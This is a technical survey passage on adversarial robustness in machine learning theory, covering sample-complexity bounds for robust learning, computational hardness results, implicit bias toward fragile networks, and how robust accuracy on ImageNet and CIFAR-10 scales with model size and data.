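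For other classes the adversarial VC dimension can be much larger than V. Cullina and colleagues give a class in which each member labels one point of an integer grid plus and everything else minus. Its VC dimension is 1. If an adversary can change every coordinate by 1, its adversarial VC dimension is at least d, and the standard guarantee gets worse accordingly. Yet robust learning is trivial here. Every neighbourhood contains points that a given member labels minus, so no member is robustly right about a plus input. The rule "always minus" is outside the class, but it does at least as well as any member and needs no data.

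### When the learner must stay inside the class

A proper learner must output a member of the class, while an improper one may output any classifier. In ordinary learning, requiring the learner to be proper makes little difference. Montasser and colleagues proved that under attack this requirement can make learning impossible, even when V is 1.

Suppose 300 points all have the true label plus and are so far apart that their neighbourhoods do not overlap. For every choice of 100 of them, the class contains one classifier that wrongly labels one spot in the neighbourhood of each chosen point minus, and labels everything else plus. No two classifiers label the same spot minus. Labelling two points in all four ways would take one classifier that labels both minus and another that labels only the first minus, so the class can't do it and its VC dimension is 1.

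Now suppose that the data come from only 200 of the points. The classifier whose flaws all lie near the other 100 has zero robust error. A proper learner given 100 examples can avoid flaws near those, but at least 200 points remain unseen, and at least half of them are in the data. The learner must put 100 flaws somewhere and cannot determine which unseen points are outside the data. On average, at least 50 flaws fall near points in the data, so the average robust error is at least 25%. By combining such families for every sample size, Montasser and colleagues get a single class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples. Every classifier in the 300-point class labels the unperturbed points correctly, so ordinary learning of that class needs no data.

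Robust empirical risk minimisation, the standard formal model of adversarial training, picks the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the training set. It is therefore a proper learner, and the example applies to it. However, nobody has shown that practical networks form a class like the one in the example, a question Montasser and colleagues left open.

An improper learner can succeed on every class of finite VC dimension. The 2019 method repeatedly trains on small groups of about V examples, each time giving more weight to perturbed inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and then takes a majority vote of the classifiers. The vote makes no robust errors on the training set, and one can reconstruct it from about V·V* of the training examples. A rule that depends on so few examples but classifies all the others correctly probably has a small error on new data. On the order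 of V·V*/β examples, up to logarithmic factors, are therefore enough if some member of the class makes no robust errors.

Here V* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class whose outputs take every possible combination of labels as the input varies. It is of order V for linear classifiers but can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1. Ignoring constants, the bound can therefore reach about 4 billion examples when V = 20 and β = 1%, compared with about 2,000 for ordinary learning.

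No result showed that any problem needed 4 billion. The lower bound in the same paper is of order S/β, where S is the robust shattering dimension. S counts points that an adversary could reach from either a plus input or a minus input, when the class can handle every combination of the two cases. It is never larger than V and can be far smaller. For example, if the adversary can turn any input into any other, V can be infinite, but only the two constant answers are worth considering, and one example is enough to choose between them if either is always right.

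### The gap closes in 2026

For seven years, no one knew where between these bounds the true value lay. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still gives the known bounds as exponential in V. Researchers had obtained bounds roughly linear in V for an easier task, which compares the learner with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius than the one used to test the learner.

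*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) removed the exponential without this concession, for the case where some member of the class makes no robust errors. Weeks later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) independently proved the same bound of order V/β, and a bound of order V/β² for the general case. Both bounds match what ordinary learning requires and hold for every rule about which perturbations the adversary may use.

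Hanneke and Shaeiri's method keeps each training example with probability 1/2, picks a member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the selection, and takes a majority vote over all possible selections. Suppose some member makes no robust errors on the training set. For each training example, we apply the method to the other examples and test the resulting vote on the neighbourhood of the one left out. Let q be the number of examples that fail this test. For each of them, we fix one perturbed input that the vote gets wrong.

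Half of all selections omit a given example, and at least half of those lead to a classifier that mislabels its fixed input. On average, then, a selection's classifier mislabels at least q/4 of the fixed inputs, which requires at least 1/16 of the selections to mislabel q/5 or more. But a classifier trained on an example labels its whole neighbourhood correctly. To mislabel a particular set of q/5 fixed inputs, a selection must have omitted all the corresponding examples, and only a share 2^(−q/5) of selections do so. When q is at least V, a class of VC dimension V can produce at most (2.72·q/V)^V different patterns of errors on q inputs. Therefore

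1/16 ≤ (2.72·q/V)^V · 2^(−q/5)

The last factor shrinks exponentially as q grows, and the inequality fails once q exceeds 60V. Since a missing example is statistically equivalent to a new one, the average robust error on new data is at most about 60V/n. For V = 20, 120,000 examples bring this bound down to about 1%.

This argument doesn't depend on the size of the neighbourhoods, because it needs only one bad perturbation per example. Voting also works for the class of flawed classifiers above. No two of them share a flaw, so the vote is wrong at a spot only if more than half of the selections lead to the same classifier.

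The amount of computation can still be exponential. The exact vote runs over 2ⁿ selections, though a random sample of about V* of them, plus logarithmic terms, is enough. Montasser proves a lower bound for learners that can use the class only by requesting robust minimisers. For certain classes, any such learner that makes fewer than V* requests has, on some distribution, a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. With V = 20, that can mean 2 million training runs, whereas in ordinary learning a vote among three trained predictors is enough.

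Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness has "no additional distribution-free statistical cost". This is a worst-case result, and the worst case for large networks is far from practice. A network with 10 million parameters and a fixed number of layers can have a VC dimension of at least that order, for which V/β at β = 1% is a billion examples, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether robustness is harder to learn than ordinary accuracy from that many photographs. It also assumes exact robust minimisation, which adversarial training only approximates. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that voting among adversarially trained networks might reduce robust overfitting, but they have not tested this.

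### How many of the examples need labels?

Self-training reduced the need for labels on Gaussian clusters, and *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) showed that a similar saving is possible for every distribution on which some member of the class makes no robust errors. Let N be the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way while giving each input's whole neighbourhood the same label as the input. Then about N/β labelled examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, if the learner also has as many unlabelled examples as fully supervised robust learning would need labelled ones. N is never larger than S, and the difference between them can be arbitrarily large.

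A small example on the number line shows how. Let r = 1, and suppose that either the input 0 or the input 2 occurs in the data, but not both. Every classifier in the class assigns plus to the left of 1 and minus to the right, and they differ only at 1. An adversary can move either input to 1, so the correct answer there is plus if 0 occurs and minus if 2 does. The input therefore determines the correct answer at 1 without its label. With 1,000 such pairs placed far apart, S is 1,000 and N is 0. A supervised learner has to see inputs from most of the pairs, so it collects hundreds of labels it doesn't need.

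The general method first learns an ordinary classifier from the labelled data, treating each member of the class as wrong wherever a perturbation could change its answer. This lowers the relevant dimension from V to N. The method then uses self-training, in which the classifier pseudo-labels the unlabelled data and a robust learner is trained on those labels. Attias and colleagues had to use the 2019 learner for this second step, so the number of unlabelled examples they needed depended on the product V·V*. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner reduces that number to order V/β.

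The first step also shows that if a robust classifier exists, ordinary accuracy can require fewer labels than the VC dimension suggests. For linear classifiers on inputs of length at most 1, with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, N is about 100 in any dimension, while V is 3,073 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images.

Unlabelled data reduces the need for labels less when no member of the class is perfectly robust. If the best robust error is 5%, the method guarantees only a robust error of at most 15% plus β, and for some classes no method with so few labels can guarantee less than about 7.5%. Getting within β of 5% takes at least on the order of S/β² labels, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

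### Bounds based on Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a family of functions can fit random signs. It often gives smaller bounds for networks than the VC dimension because it accounts for the size of the weights. To use it for robust error, researchers apply it to the loss at the worst perturbation of each input.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, worked this out for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attack. If the weights have ℓ2 length at most W, the attack raises the complexity by at most

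r · W · √d / √n

and the adversarial complexity is also at least a constant times this term. The factor √d appears because the sum of the absolute weights, which determines how far the attack lowers the score, can be √d times their length. If we limit that sum itself to W, the factor disappears. In experiments on MNIST, penalising the sum reduced the difference between robust training and test error, and the difference grew with the dimension.

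The extra term can be modest even when d is large. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, r·√d is 1.74. The ordinary complexity is proportional to the length of the input vectors, which is about 28 if the pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5. The attack then adds less than a tenth to the ordinary complexity.

For deep networks, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the adversarial complexity that also contains √d, while the ordinary complexity has an upper bound in which the dimension appears only in a logarithm. An upper bound for the adversarial case took longer. The usual proofs go through the network one layer at a time with the inputs held fixed, but an adversary's choice of input depends on all the layers at once. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, got around this by comparing two similar networks at a single perturbation,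 chosen so that the difference between their losses there is at least the difference between their worst losses. Their bound is of order

(B + r) · h · √(l·log l) · M₁·M₂·…·M_l / √n

for l layers, where B bounds the size of the inputs, h is the width, and each M is a limit on the norm of one layer's weights. The factor h makes the bound a thousand times larger for a network a thousand neurons wide. Xiao and co-authors removed such factors in 2024. As Peter summarises that result, the adversarial bound now equals the best one known for ordinary learning, without the extra square roots of width and dimension. Yin and colleagues' lower bound still holds for ℓ∞ attacks, so any bound of this kind must include the √d in its measure of the inputs or limit the weights more strictly.

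The amount of data the networks needed did not change between 2022 and 2024. An upper bound gives a number of examples that is enough, and a large bound may reflect only a loose proof, as the exponential bound of 2019 did. Even a lower bound on Rademacher complexity doesn't show that learning needs more examples, because the complexity limits the difference between training and test error for the worst member of the family, which the learner may never choose. For example, that difference stays large in the class of flawed classifiers, even though "always plus" makes no robust errors. To show that robustness needs more data, a theorem has to prove this for every learner, as Schmidt and colleagues' theorem does for Gaussian clusters.

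## If robust classifiers exist, why does training fail to find them?

Networks may be fragile because they are too small or were trained on too few examples. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the problem lies in the training methods, since real images from different classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

### Distances between classes of images

Yang and colleagues measured how close images with different labels come to each other, in the ℓ∞ norm, in four datasets. One of them, Restricted ImageNet, contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

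| Dataset | Usual radius r | Closest training pair | Closest test and training image | Half the training distance, divided by r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

Whenever the last column exceeds 1, some classifier labels all the training images correctly under attack. The SVHN figure leaves out a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. The test images suggest closer pairs are rare.

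The measurements also count against generalizing from a well-known example by Tsipras and colleagues, in which any very accurate classifier must be fragile. In that example, the classes overlap, and the adversary is strong enough to reverse the average value of every weakly informative feature. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

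However, separation in the ℓ∞ norm is a weak property. Two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.2 apart if just one of their 3,072 numbers differs by 0.2, and two photographs of the same class can easily differ by that much. The distances therefore show that a robust classifier exists but are little help in finding it. Li and colleagues replied that the classifier may also be too complex for a network of practical size, as it is in the worst cases behind their exponential lower bounds. Yang and colleagues constructed networks that are both accurate and robust on some of these datasets, but this does not establish how large a network must be to do well on all new images.

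A robust classifier can also exist without being learnable. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves this with tasks much like the ones behind those lower bounds. In these tasks, one coordinate reveals the label, and a learner that cannot rely on that coordinate would have to see most of an arbitrary table of labels.

More recent work studies conditions other than separation. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) cites a theorem that, for equally common classes, a robust classifier exists only if each class is localised, which roughly means that nearly all of its inputs lie in a region of very small volume. The paper works out when Gaussian classes satisfy this condition.

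### Smoothness on training and test images

Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on the same network to find out what the methods get wrong. For each test image, the researchers used an attack to search within radius r for the steepest change in the network's output, then averaged these slopes. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. The two penalty methods discourage steep or strongly curved losses near the training images. TRADES, shown at its strongest setting, penalises changes in the output within the radius.

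| Training method | Average local slope | Accuracy, unaltered test images | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Penalty on curvature | 95 | 91.4% | 26.6% | 22.1% |
| Penalty on slope | 29 | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% |
| Adversarial training | 26 | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 13 | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

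The smoother networks are generally more robust, but smoothness alone does not explain the differences in robustness. The slope penalty and adversarial training produce networks with nearly the same average slope, yet the adversarially trained network has twice the robust accuracy on test images.

The larger problem is that robust accuracy is much lower on test images than on training images. Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this gap with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES (at a weaker setting) from 54.4% to 62.4% and shrank the gap from 33 to 8 percentage points. The gap shrank mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell from 88% to 70%. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the robust test accuracy of TRADES from 48.6% to 52.3% but slightly lowered that of adversarial training.

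These results show that better training can help, but not that training is the main obstacle. A network that does well on its training images and badly on new ones may have had too few examples, which is how Schmidt and colleagues had interpreted the same pattern.

### When finding the classifier takes too much computation

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known methods fail:

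1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much data.
3. The data are sufficient, but the computation is infeasible.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They argue against the second and show that the third is possible.

Their argument about data assumes a list of N candidate tasks, each with a robust classifier. A learner that knows the list but not which task it faces can try all N classifiers and keep the one with the fewest robust errors on the training set. This takes on the order of log N examples. Schmidt and colleagues' hardest Gaussian tasks amount to about 2^d candidates, so on the order of d examples are enough. If a neural network with m weights and l layers can generate the images of each class, about m·l examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For a million weights and ten layers, that is 10 million examples, or 200 times the CIFAR-10 training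 set. The result shows that robust learning in such cases doesn't require exponentially many examples, though it may still require more than anyone has.

Trying every candidate is infeasible when there are 2^3072 of them. Most practical problems have shortcuts, so Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn construct a task where shortcuts are hard to find by hiding the difference between the classes in a few unknown directions.

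A small version has one hidden direction, along which inputs of the first class take the values −1 and +1 with equal probability. Inputs of the second class take the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 or +√3 with probability 1/6 each. In all other directions, both classes are standard Gaussian. Anyone who knows the hidden direction can classify an input from its value along that direction, even after an adversary has moved the input by 0.36. But in both classes this value has mean 0 and variance 1, just like a standard Gaussian, so the averages and correlations of the coordinates are the same for both classes and don't help find the hidden direction. The lowest power whose average differs between the classes is the fourth. Along the hidden direction, its average is 1 for the first class and 3 for the second.

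The full construction uses more values in each hidden direction, so that both classes match a Gaussian in many more such averages. It also uses several hidden directions, which increases the distance between the classes. It then adds one coordinate that equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can learn the label from this coordinate, but an adversary with a radius above ρ can erase the difference.

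The hardness proof applies to learners that use only statistical queries. Such a learner chooses a function of the input and receives the function's average over each class, with a small error, but never sees individual examples. Gradient descent and most other standard methods can work this way. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove that robust learning then takes a number of queries exponential in some power of d, even if the answers' errors are exponentially small. With unlimited computation, order d examples would be enough.

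*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the hardness result to every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random string into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random string. Suppose one class contains random strings of 1,000 bits, and the other contains 1,000-bit strings generated from 500-bit seeds. There are at most 2^500 generated strings, so a random string almost certainly differs from all of them in more than 50 bits. The rule "within 25 bits of a generated string" therefore separates the classes even if an adversary flips 25 bits. But no efficient algorithm can compute this rule, because such an algorithm could distinguish generated strings from random ones.

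They then use a generator whose secret key is two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can efficiently tell unperturbed generated strings from random ones. Without the primes, no efficient algorithm can do this under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is that no efficient algorithm can recognise square numbers modulo the product of two unknown primes. In principle, the number of examples needed is only of the order of the key's length. As before, one extra coordinate makes ordinary learning easy.

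Both tasks are highly artificial. Apart from the added coordinate, their inputs look like noise to anyone who does not know the secret. By contrast, people easily recognise a slightly perturbed photograph, so a robust classifier for photographs can be computed, but this does not show that a network can learn one efficiently from 50,000 images. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call whether robust learning is also hard for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis.

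Computational hardness can also protect a classifier. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a classifier for which small adversarial perturbations exist, but an attacker with limited computation has a much harder time finding them.

### Why ordinary training can end at a fragile network

Ordinary training measures loss only on unperturbed inputs, so a robust network and a fragile one that fit the data equally well have the same loss. Which one training finds depends on the algorithm's implicit bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) prove that for some training sets this bias leads to fragile networks.

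One of their examples has d training inputs. The i-th input has the value √d in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, and half of the labels are plus. A two-layer network with one neuron per input can fit them with either of two kinds of neuron, where a is the neuron's coordinate of the input:

ReLU(2a/√d − 1) or ReLU(a/√d)

In both networks, each neuron's output counts positively or negatively according to its example's label, and every training input gets a score of exactly +1 or −1. For d = 3,072, each input has length 55. In the first network, a neuron's output stays at 0 until its coordinate reaches about 28, and no perturbation shorter than that changes how the network classifies a training input. In the second network, any increase in a neuron's coordinate raises its output. Adding 0.072 to each of the 1,536 "minus" coordinates lowers the score of a plus input from 1 to −1. This perturbation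 has length 2.8, and its length does not grow with d.

The second network has smaller parameters. The sum of their squares is about 3,100, compared with 6,100 for the first. This matters because of an earlier theorem about gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If gradient flow with the usual logistic loss gets every training label right, its parameters keep growing, but their proportions approach a stationary point of this problem:

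minimise the sum of the squared parameters, with every training score at least 1 on the correct side

Solving this problem maximises the distance from the training inputs to the boundary for a linear classifier, but it can make that distance small for a two-layer network.

Vardi and colleagues prove that if the n training inputs are nearly orthogonal and not too numerous, the network at every stationary point is non-robust. A single perturbation of length about √(d/n), added to some training examples and subtracted from others, changes the network's label for all of them, although a network with n neurons exists that tolerates perturbations of order √d. Making the trained network wider does not help. The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works against every two-layer network that gradient flow might reach on those data.

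For random inputs, the theorem holds only for up to about √d examples, which is 55 for d = 3,072. In experiments with random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, the weakness persisted with as many as d^1.5 examples, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons barely changed the length of the perturbation. But the researchers trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, much further than engineers normally do. The theorem also concerns robustness on the training set, not on new data.

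*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the result to clustered data, on which the trained networks also classify new unaltered inputs well. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe what such a network learns from k clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, whose centres have length √d and are at right angles to one another. Gradient descent from small initial weights makes each neuron's weights close to an average of many centres, instead of devoting separate neurons to separate clusters.

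Averaging over the clusters reduces robustness. The averaged score adds the input's inner products with the plus centres, subtracts those with the minus centres and divides by d. It equals +1 or −1 at a cluster centre. Its slope is √(k/d), because the contributions of the k centres combine, so a perturbation of length √(d/k) can bring the score to zero. With d = 3,072 and k = 100, that length is 5.5, whereas a network that treats the clusters separately can tolerate perturbations of order 55.

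Li, Pan and colleagues prove that training the same kind of network to predict which cluster each input belongs to, and then grouping the clusters into classes, restores robustness of order √d. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, more detailed labels also improved robustness without adversarial training. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) keeps the original labels and replaces ReLU with a polynomial version. On similar clustered data, neurons then tend to learn individual cluster centres, which makes the network much more robust.

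Even when training approaches the most robust solution, it can be slow. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a two-neuron network trained on the inputs −1 and +1, for which the best boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary toward 0, but from almost every starting point the distance shrinks only as 1/ln(t) after t steps. At that rate, a boundary that is 0.1 away after 10,000 steps gets to 0.05 only after 100 million. Smorodinsky and colleagues consider faster convergence in large networks highly improbable. In the two-neuron example, however, a boundary at 0.1 still leaves a margin of 0.9 out of a possible 1, so slow convergence alone does not make this network fragile.

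### Enough parameters without robustness

Under the law of robustness, fitting noisy labels smoothly takes about nd parameters. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, asked whether training finds a smooth fit once a model is that large. They studied two simplified kinds of two-layer network and measured sensitivity, the slope of the output at a new input multiplied by the input's length. A robust model's sensitivity should not grow with n or d.

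In a random-feature model, the first layer keeps its random initial weights and training sets only the output weights. Bombari and colleagues prove that for noisy labels and activations such as tanh, the model's sensitivity is at least of order n^(1/6). Their result requires n to be somewhat smaller than d^1.5 and the number of parameters p to exceed a minimum well above n and d. For n = 50,000 the bound is only about 6, ignoring constants, but it does not fall as p grows, while the law's bound √(nd/p) falls towards zero. This is because adding random neurons brings the trained function closer to a fixed, steep limit that depends on the data and the activation.

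The other model is the neural tangent kernel, which replaces a network with its linear approximation around the initial weights. It describes some very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. With an even activation, such as x², and at least as many neurons as examples, the model's sensitivity is at most about √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. It is therefore robust in this sense once p is somewhat larger than nd, in line with the law.

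The activation also made a large difference in experiments. With tanh, the sensitivity of both models levelled off as they grew, while with x² it kept falling. Bombari and colleagues saw a similar difference on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

So having nd parameters is necessary under the law's assumptions but not sufficient, as Peter also concludes from these results. The law sets a minimum steepness for every function in a family that fits the data, but training selects one function, which may be much steeper than that minimum.

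The positive result is limited to at most about d neurons, so it can guarantee robustness only when n is at most about d, or roughly 3,000 examples for images the size of CIFAR-10's. Because the activation is even, the model also gives x and −x the same output, so it cannot separate the clusters centred at u and −u in the earlier example. Finally, a small slope at new inputs does not imply a small Lipschitz constant, because the function may be steep near the training points.

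### Telling the explanations apart

The theorems about implicit bias concern networks trained without an adversary. They help explain why ordinary networks are fragile, but not why the best adversarially trained networks still have a robust error of about 25% on CIFAR-10. Bombari and colleagues leave adversarial training to future work.

Network size would be the easiest explanation to rule out for a particular dataset. One network of ordinary size with low robust error on new images would be enough, even if it was found by imitating a much larger network or training on far more data. Failing to find one would be weak evidence that none exists, because the search might have been poor.

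To find out whether robustness is limited by a lack of data or by a poor training method, researchers could change only the training method and keep the network and images fixed. A large gain in robust accuracy on new images would show that the data had been sufficient for at least the higher accuracy. The experiments with more detailed labels come close to this test, but the labels also give the learner new information. Changing the activation adds no information, but it changes which functions the network can represent.

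Experiments alone cannot establish that no efficient method exists for finding robust classifiers. A proof would need a mathematical description of natural images, and researchers have not agreed on one. But an efficient method that worked would rule out computational hardness for the images it was tested on.

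## Do real models need the sizes the theory predicts?

Under the law of robustness, a smooth fit below the noise level takes about nd parameters. Bubeck and Sellke compared this number with the sizes of robust networks for MNIST and ImageNet, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Other researchers have since trained larger networks on far more images, which allows further comparisons.

### Handwritten digits

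Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained networks of several sizes on MNIST's 60,000 training images. Robust accuracy on test images jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then rose to about 95% at 3 million.

Each image has 784 pixels, so nd is 47 million, well above both sizes. But the images probably lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, and Bubeck and Sellke hope the law still holds with an "effective dimension" in place of d. For effective dimensions between 15 and 150, the law predicts a minimum of 1 to 10 million parameters.

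They consider the law's prediction far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which gives 60,000. That depends on which part of the curve we compare it with. The size of 3 million falls within the law's range, but the jump at 200,000 is closer to the classical figure. It is about three times that figure and a fifth of the law's lowest one.

Bubeck and Sellke admit that the comparison relies on several uncertain steps. They don't know the effective dimension. They set the noise level at a couple of percent, roughly a good model's ordinary error rate on MNIST. Their theorem uses the ℓ2 norm, but the attacks used ℓ∞. Bubeck and Sellke believe, but haven't proved, that a similar law holds for ℓ∞. The theorem also doesn't cover robust error on new images, which is what Mądry and colleagues measured.

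These choices can change the prediction by more than the gap between it and the measurements. The figure nd leaves out the noise level σ², but an exact fit with Lipschitz constant L takes only about σ²nd/L² parameters. If 2% of ±1 labels are random flips, σ² is about 0.08, and the predicted range for L = 1 drops to 70,000–700,000 parameters. Allowing L = 3 would divide that range by another nine. It isn't clear which L corresponds to the attacks, since a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 0.3 on 784 pixels can have an ℓ2 length of 8.4.

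The law doesn't explain the jump either. With ten classes, a constant answer is right about 10% of the time, so the smallest networks had learned nothing that survived the attack. Yet the law allows a small network to be smooth if it fits the training data only down to the noise level, which on MNIST would mean an error of only about 2%. Something else must have limited these networks, perhaps the training method or the size needed to represent any robust classifier for digits.

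### The ImageNet prediction

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke use n = 14 million images with about 200,000 numbers each. They guess that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000, and estimate that a robust model needs at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robust ImageNet networks had between 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters at the time. They suggest that good robust models for ImageNet may not exist yet because networks are still too small.

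Both factors in the product are doubtful. Bubeck and Sellke also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, a size already in use. They distrust such estimates because a small surface acts like one with more dimensions. On a k-dimensional sphere of radius s, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by about L·s/√k, the same amount as on a sphere of radius 1 with k/s² dimensions. So if the images formed 40-dimensional clusters with a radius of 0.2, each cluster would count as 1,000-dimensional. Bubeck and Sellke don't estimate the radius for real images, so their argument doesn't determine the effective dimension.

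The number of images is also too high for these networks. The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million images, but the usual benchmark uses a subset of 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. Of the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel compared, 29 used no additional training data. The table gives nd for different choices, with a last row for a collection of captioned web images that researchers have since used for adversarial training.

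| Training images n | Effective dimension 40 | Effective dimension 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million (1,000 classes) | 51 million | 1.3 billion |
| 14 million (full ImageNet) | 560 million | 14 billion |
| 1.3 billion (web images) | 52 billion | 1.3 trillion |

With the smaller set and an effective dimension of 40, ordinary networks passed the required size years ago.

### The largest robust ImageNet networks

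Researchers usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020. It runs four attacks that need no tuning for each model. Two follow the gradients of different losses, one searches for the nearest point with another label, and the last uses only the network's outputs. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail. A single attack can make a network seem more robust than it is. For example, *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that a CIFAR-10 network gets 78.2% accuracy under a 50-step gradient attack but 75.3% under AutoAttack.

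In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe what appears to be the largest adversarially trained ImageNet network, with 1 billion parameters, about five times as many as the largest before it. To limit the computation needed to train it on over a billion web images, they began with images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and a one-step attack, then trained briefly on larger images with a three-step attack. Since web images have captions instead of class labels, the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption.

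The table compares it with four smaller networks from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). All the attacks have ℓ∞ radius 4/255.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
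| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |
| ViT-g, trained on web images | 1 billion | – | 71.0% |

Robust accuracy rises with size, but the models also differ in other ways. The ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule than the next three, and the two networks with almost 200 million parameters differ by two points. Wang, Li and colleagues increased the number of images about a thousandfold while increasing the model size fivefold. Their network beat the previous record by 11.4 points, but we can't tell from that comparison how much of the gain came from size.

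Training on web images can also give a good deal of robustness without any ImageNet labels. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained another large network to match images with captions. It classified 60.0% of ImageNet test images correctly under attack at the same radius.

According to the table of products, a smooth fit below the noise level on 1.3 billion images would need at least 52 billion parameters. The 1-billion-parameter network has fewer parameters than training images, which is generally too few to memorise the noise in its data, so the law doesn't limit how smooth the network can be. Its robustness is evidence that a network can do well with far fewer than nd parameters if it has too much data to memorise.

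The original prediction of 10¹⁰ parameters remains untested. Hu and colleagues' largest LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters, but its robustness comes from its design rather than adversarial training. Bubeck and Sellke did not say what robust accuracy would count as good, so it is hard to tell whether 71% robust accuracy at a tenth of the predicted size contradicts them.

### Networks that already exceed nd

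CIFAR-10 allows a cleaner comparison, because networks have passed the predicted size even if every number in the image counts as a dimension. For its 50,000 training images, nd is 154 million. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) adversarially trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters. They varied the loss, activation, number of attack steps and training length, and trained with and without a million synthetic images. The best network reached 60.14% accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

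Having more than nd parameters did not bring high robust accuracy. This is consistent with the law, which gives only a minimum size. Results on CIFAR-100 also suggest that exceeding this minimum is not enough. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10, and the images are the same size, so nd is identical. Yet the best robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison is 45% for CIFAR-100 and 75% for CIFAR-10.

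Debenedetti and colleagues also fitted a formula for the best accuracy at each level of computation:

accuracy = C · (computation)^0.01

With this exponent, ten times the computation raises an accuracy of 60% to only 61.4%. Reaching 70% would take about 5 million times as much, though this factor is very uncertain because the exponent is heavily rounded. They concluded that more computation alone would not solve the problem. The fit combines runs with and without synthetic images, and they noted that accuracy grew faster with computation in the runs with synthetic images.

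Their networks may also have fallen short for reasons unrelated to size. When they repeated a published training set-up as closely as they could, they got 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58% and could not find the cause. This gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

### Scaling laws with synthetic images

A generative model trained to imitate a real dataset can produce as many synthetic training images as researchers want. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used up to 300 million of these images for CIFAR-10, compared with one million in the earlier study. They call their results the first scaling laws for adversarial training, although Debenedetti and colleagues had already published their formula, which did not account for image quality.

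Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs. For the scaling laws they used eight networks with 6 to 316 million parameters and between 5 and 100 million synthetic images, and the networks saw almost every image only once. The images came from seven generators of different quality. They then fitted the test loss with

loss = A/p^α + B/n^β + E

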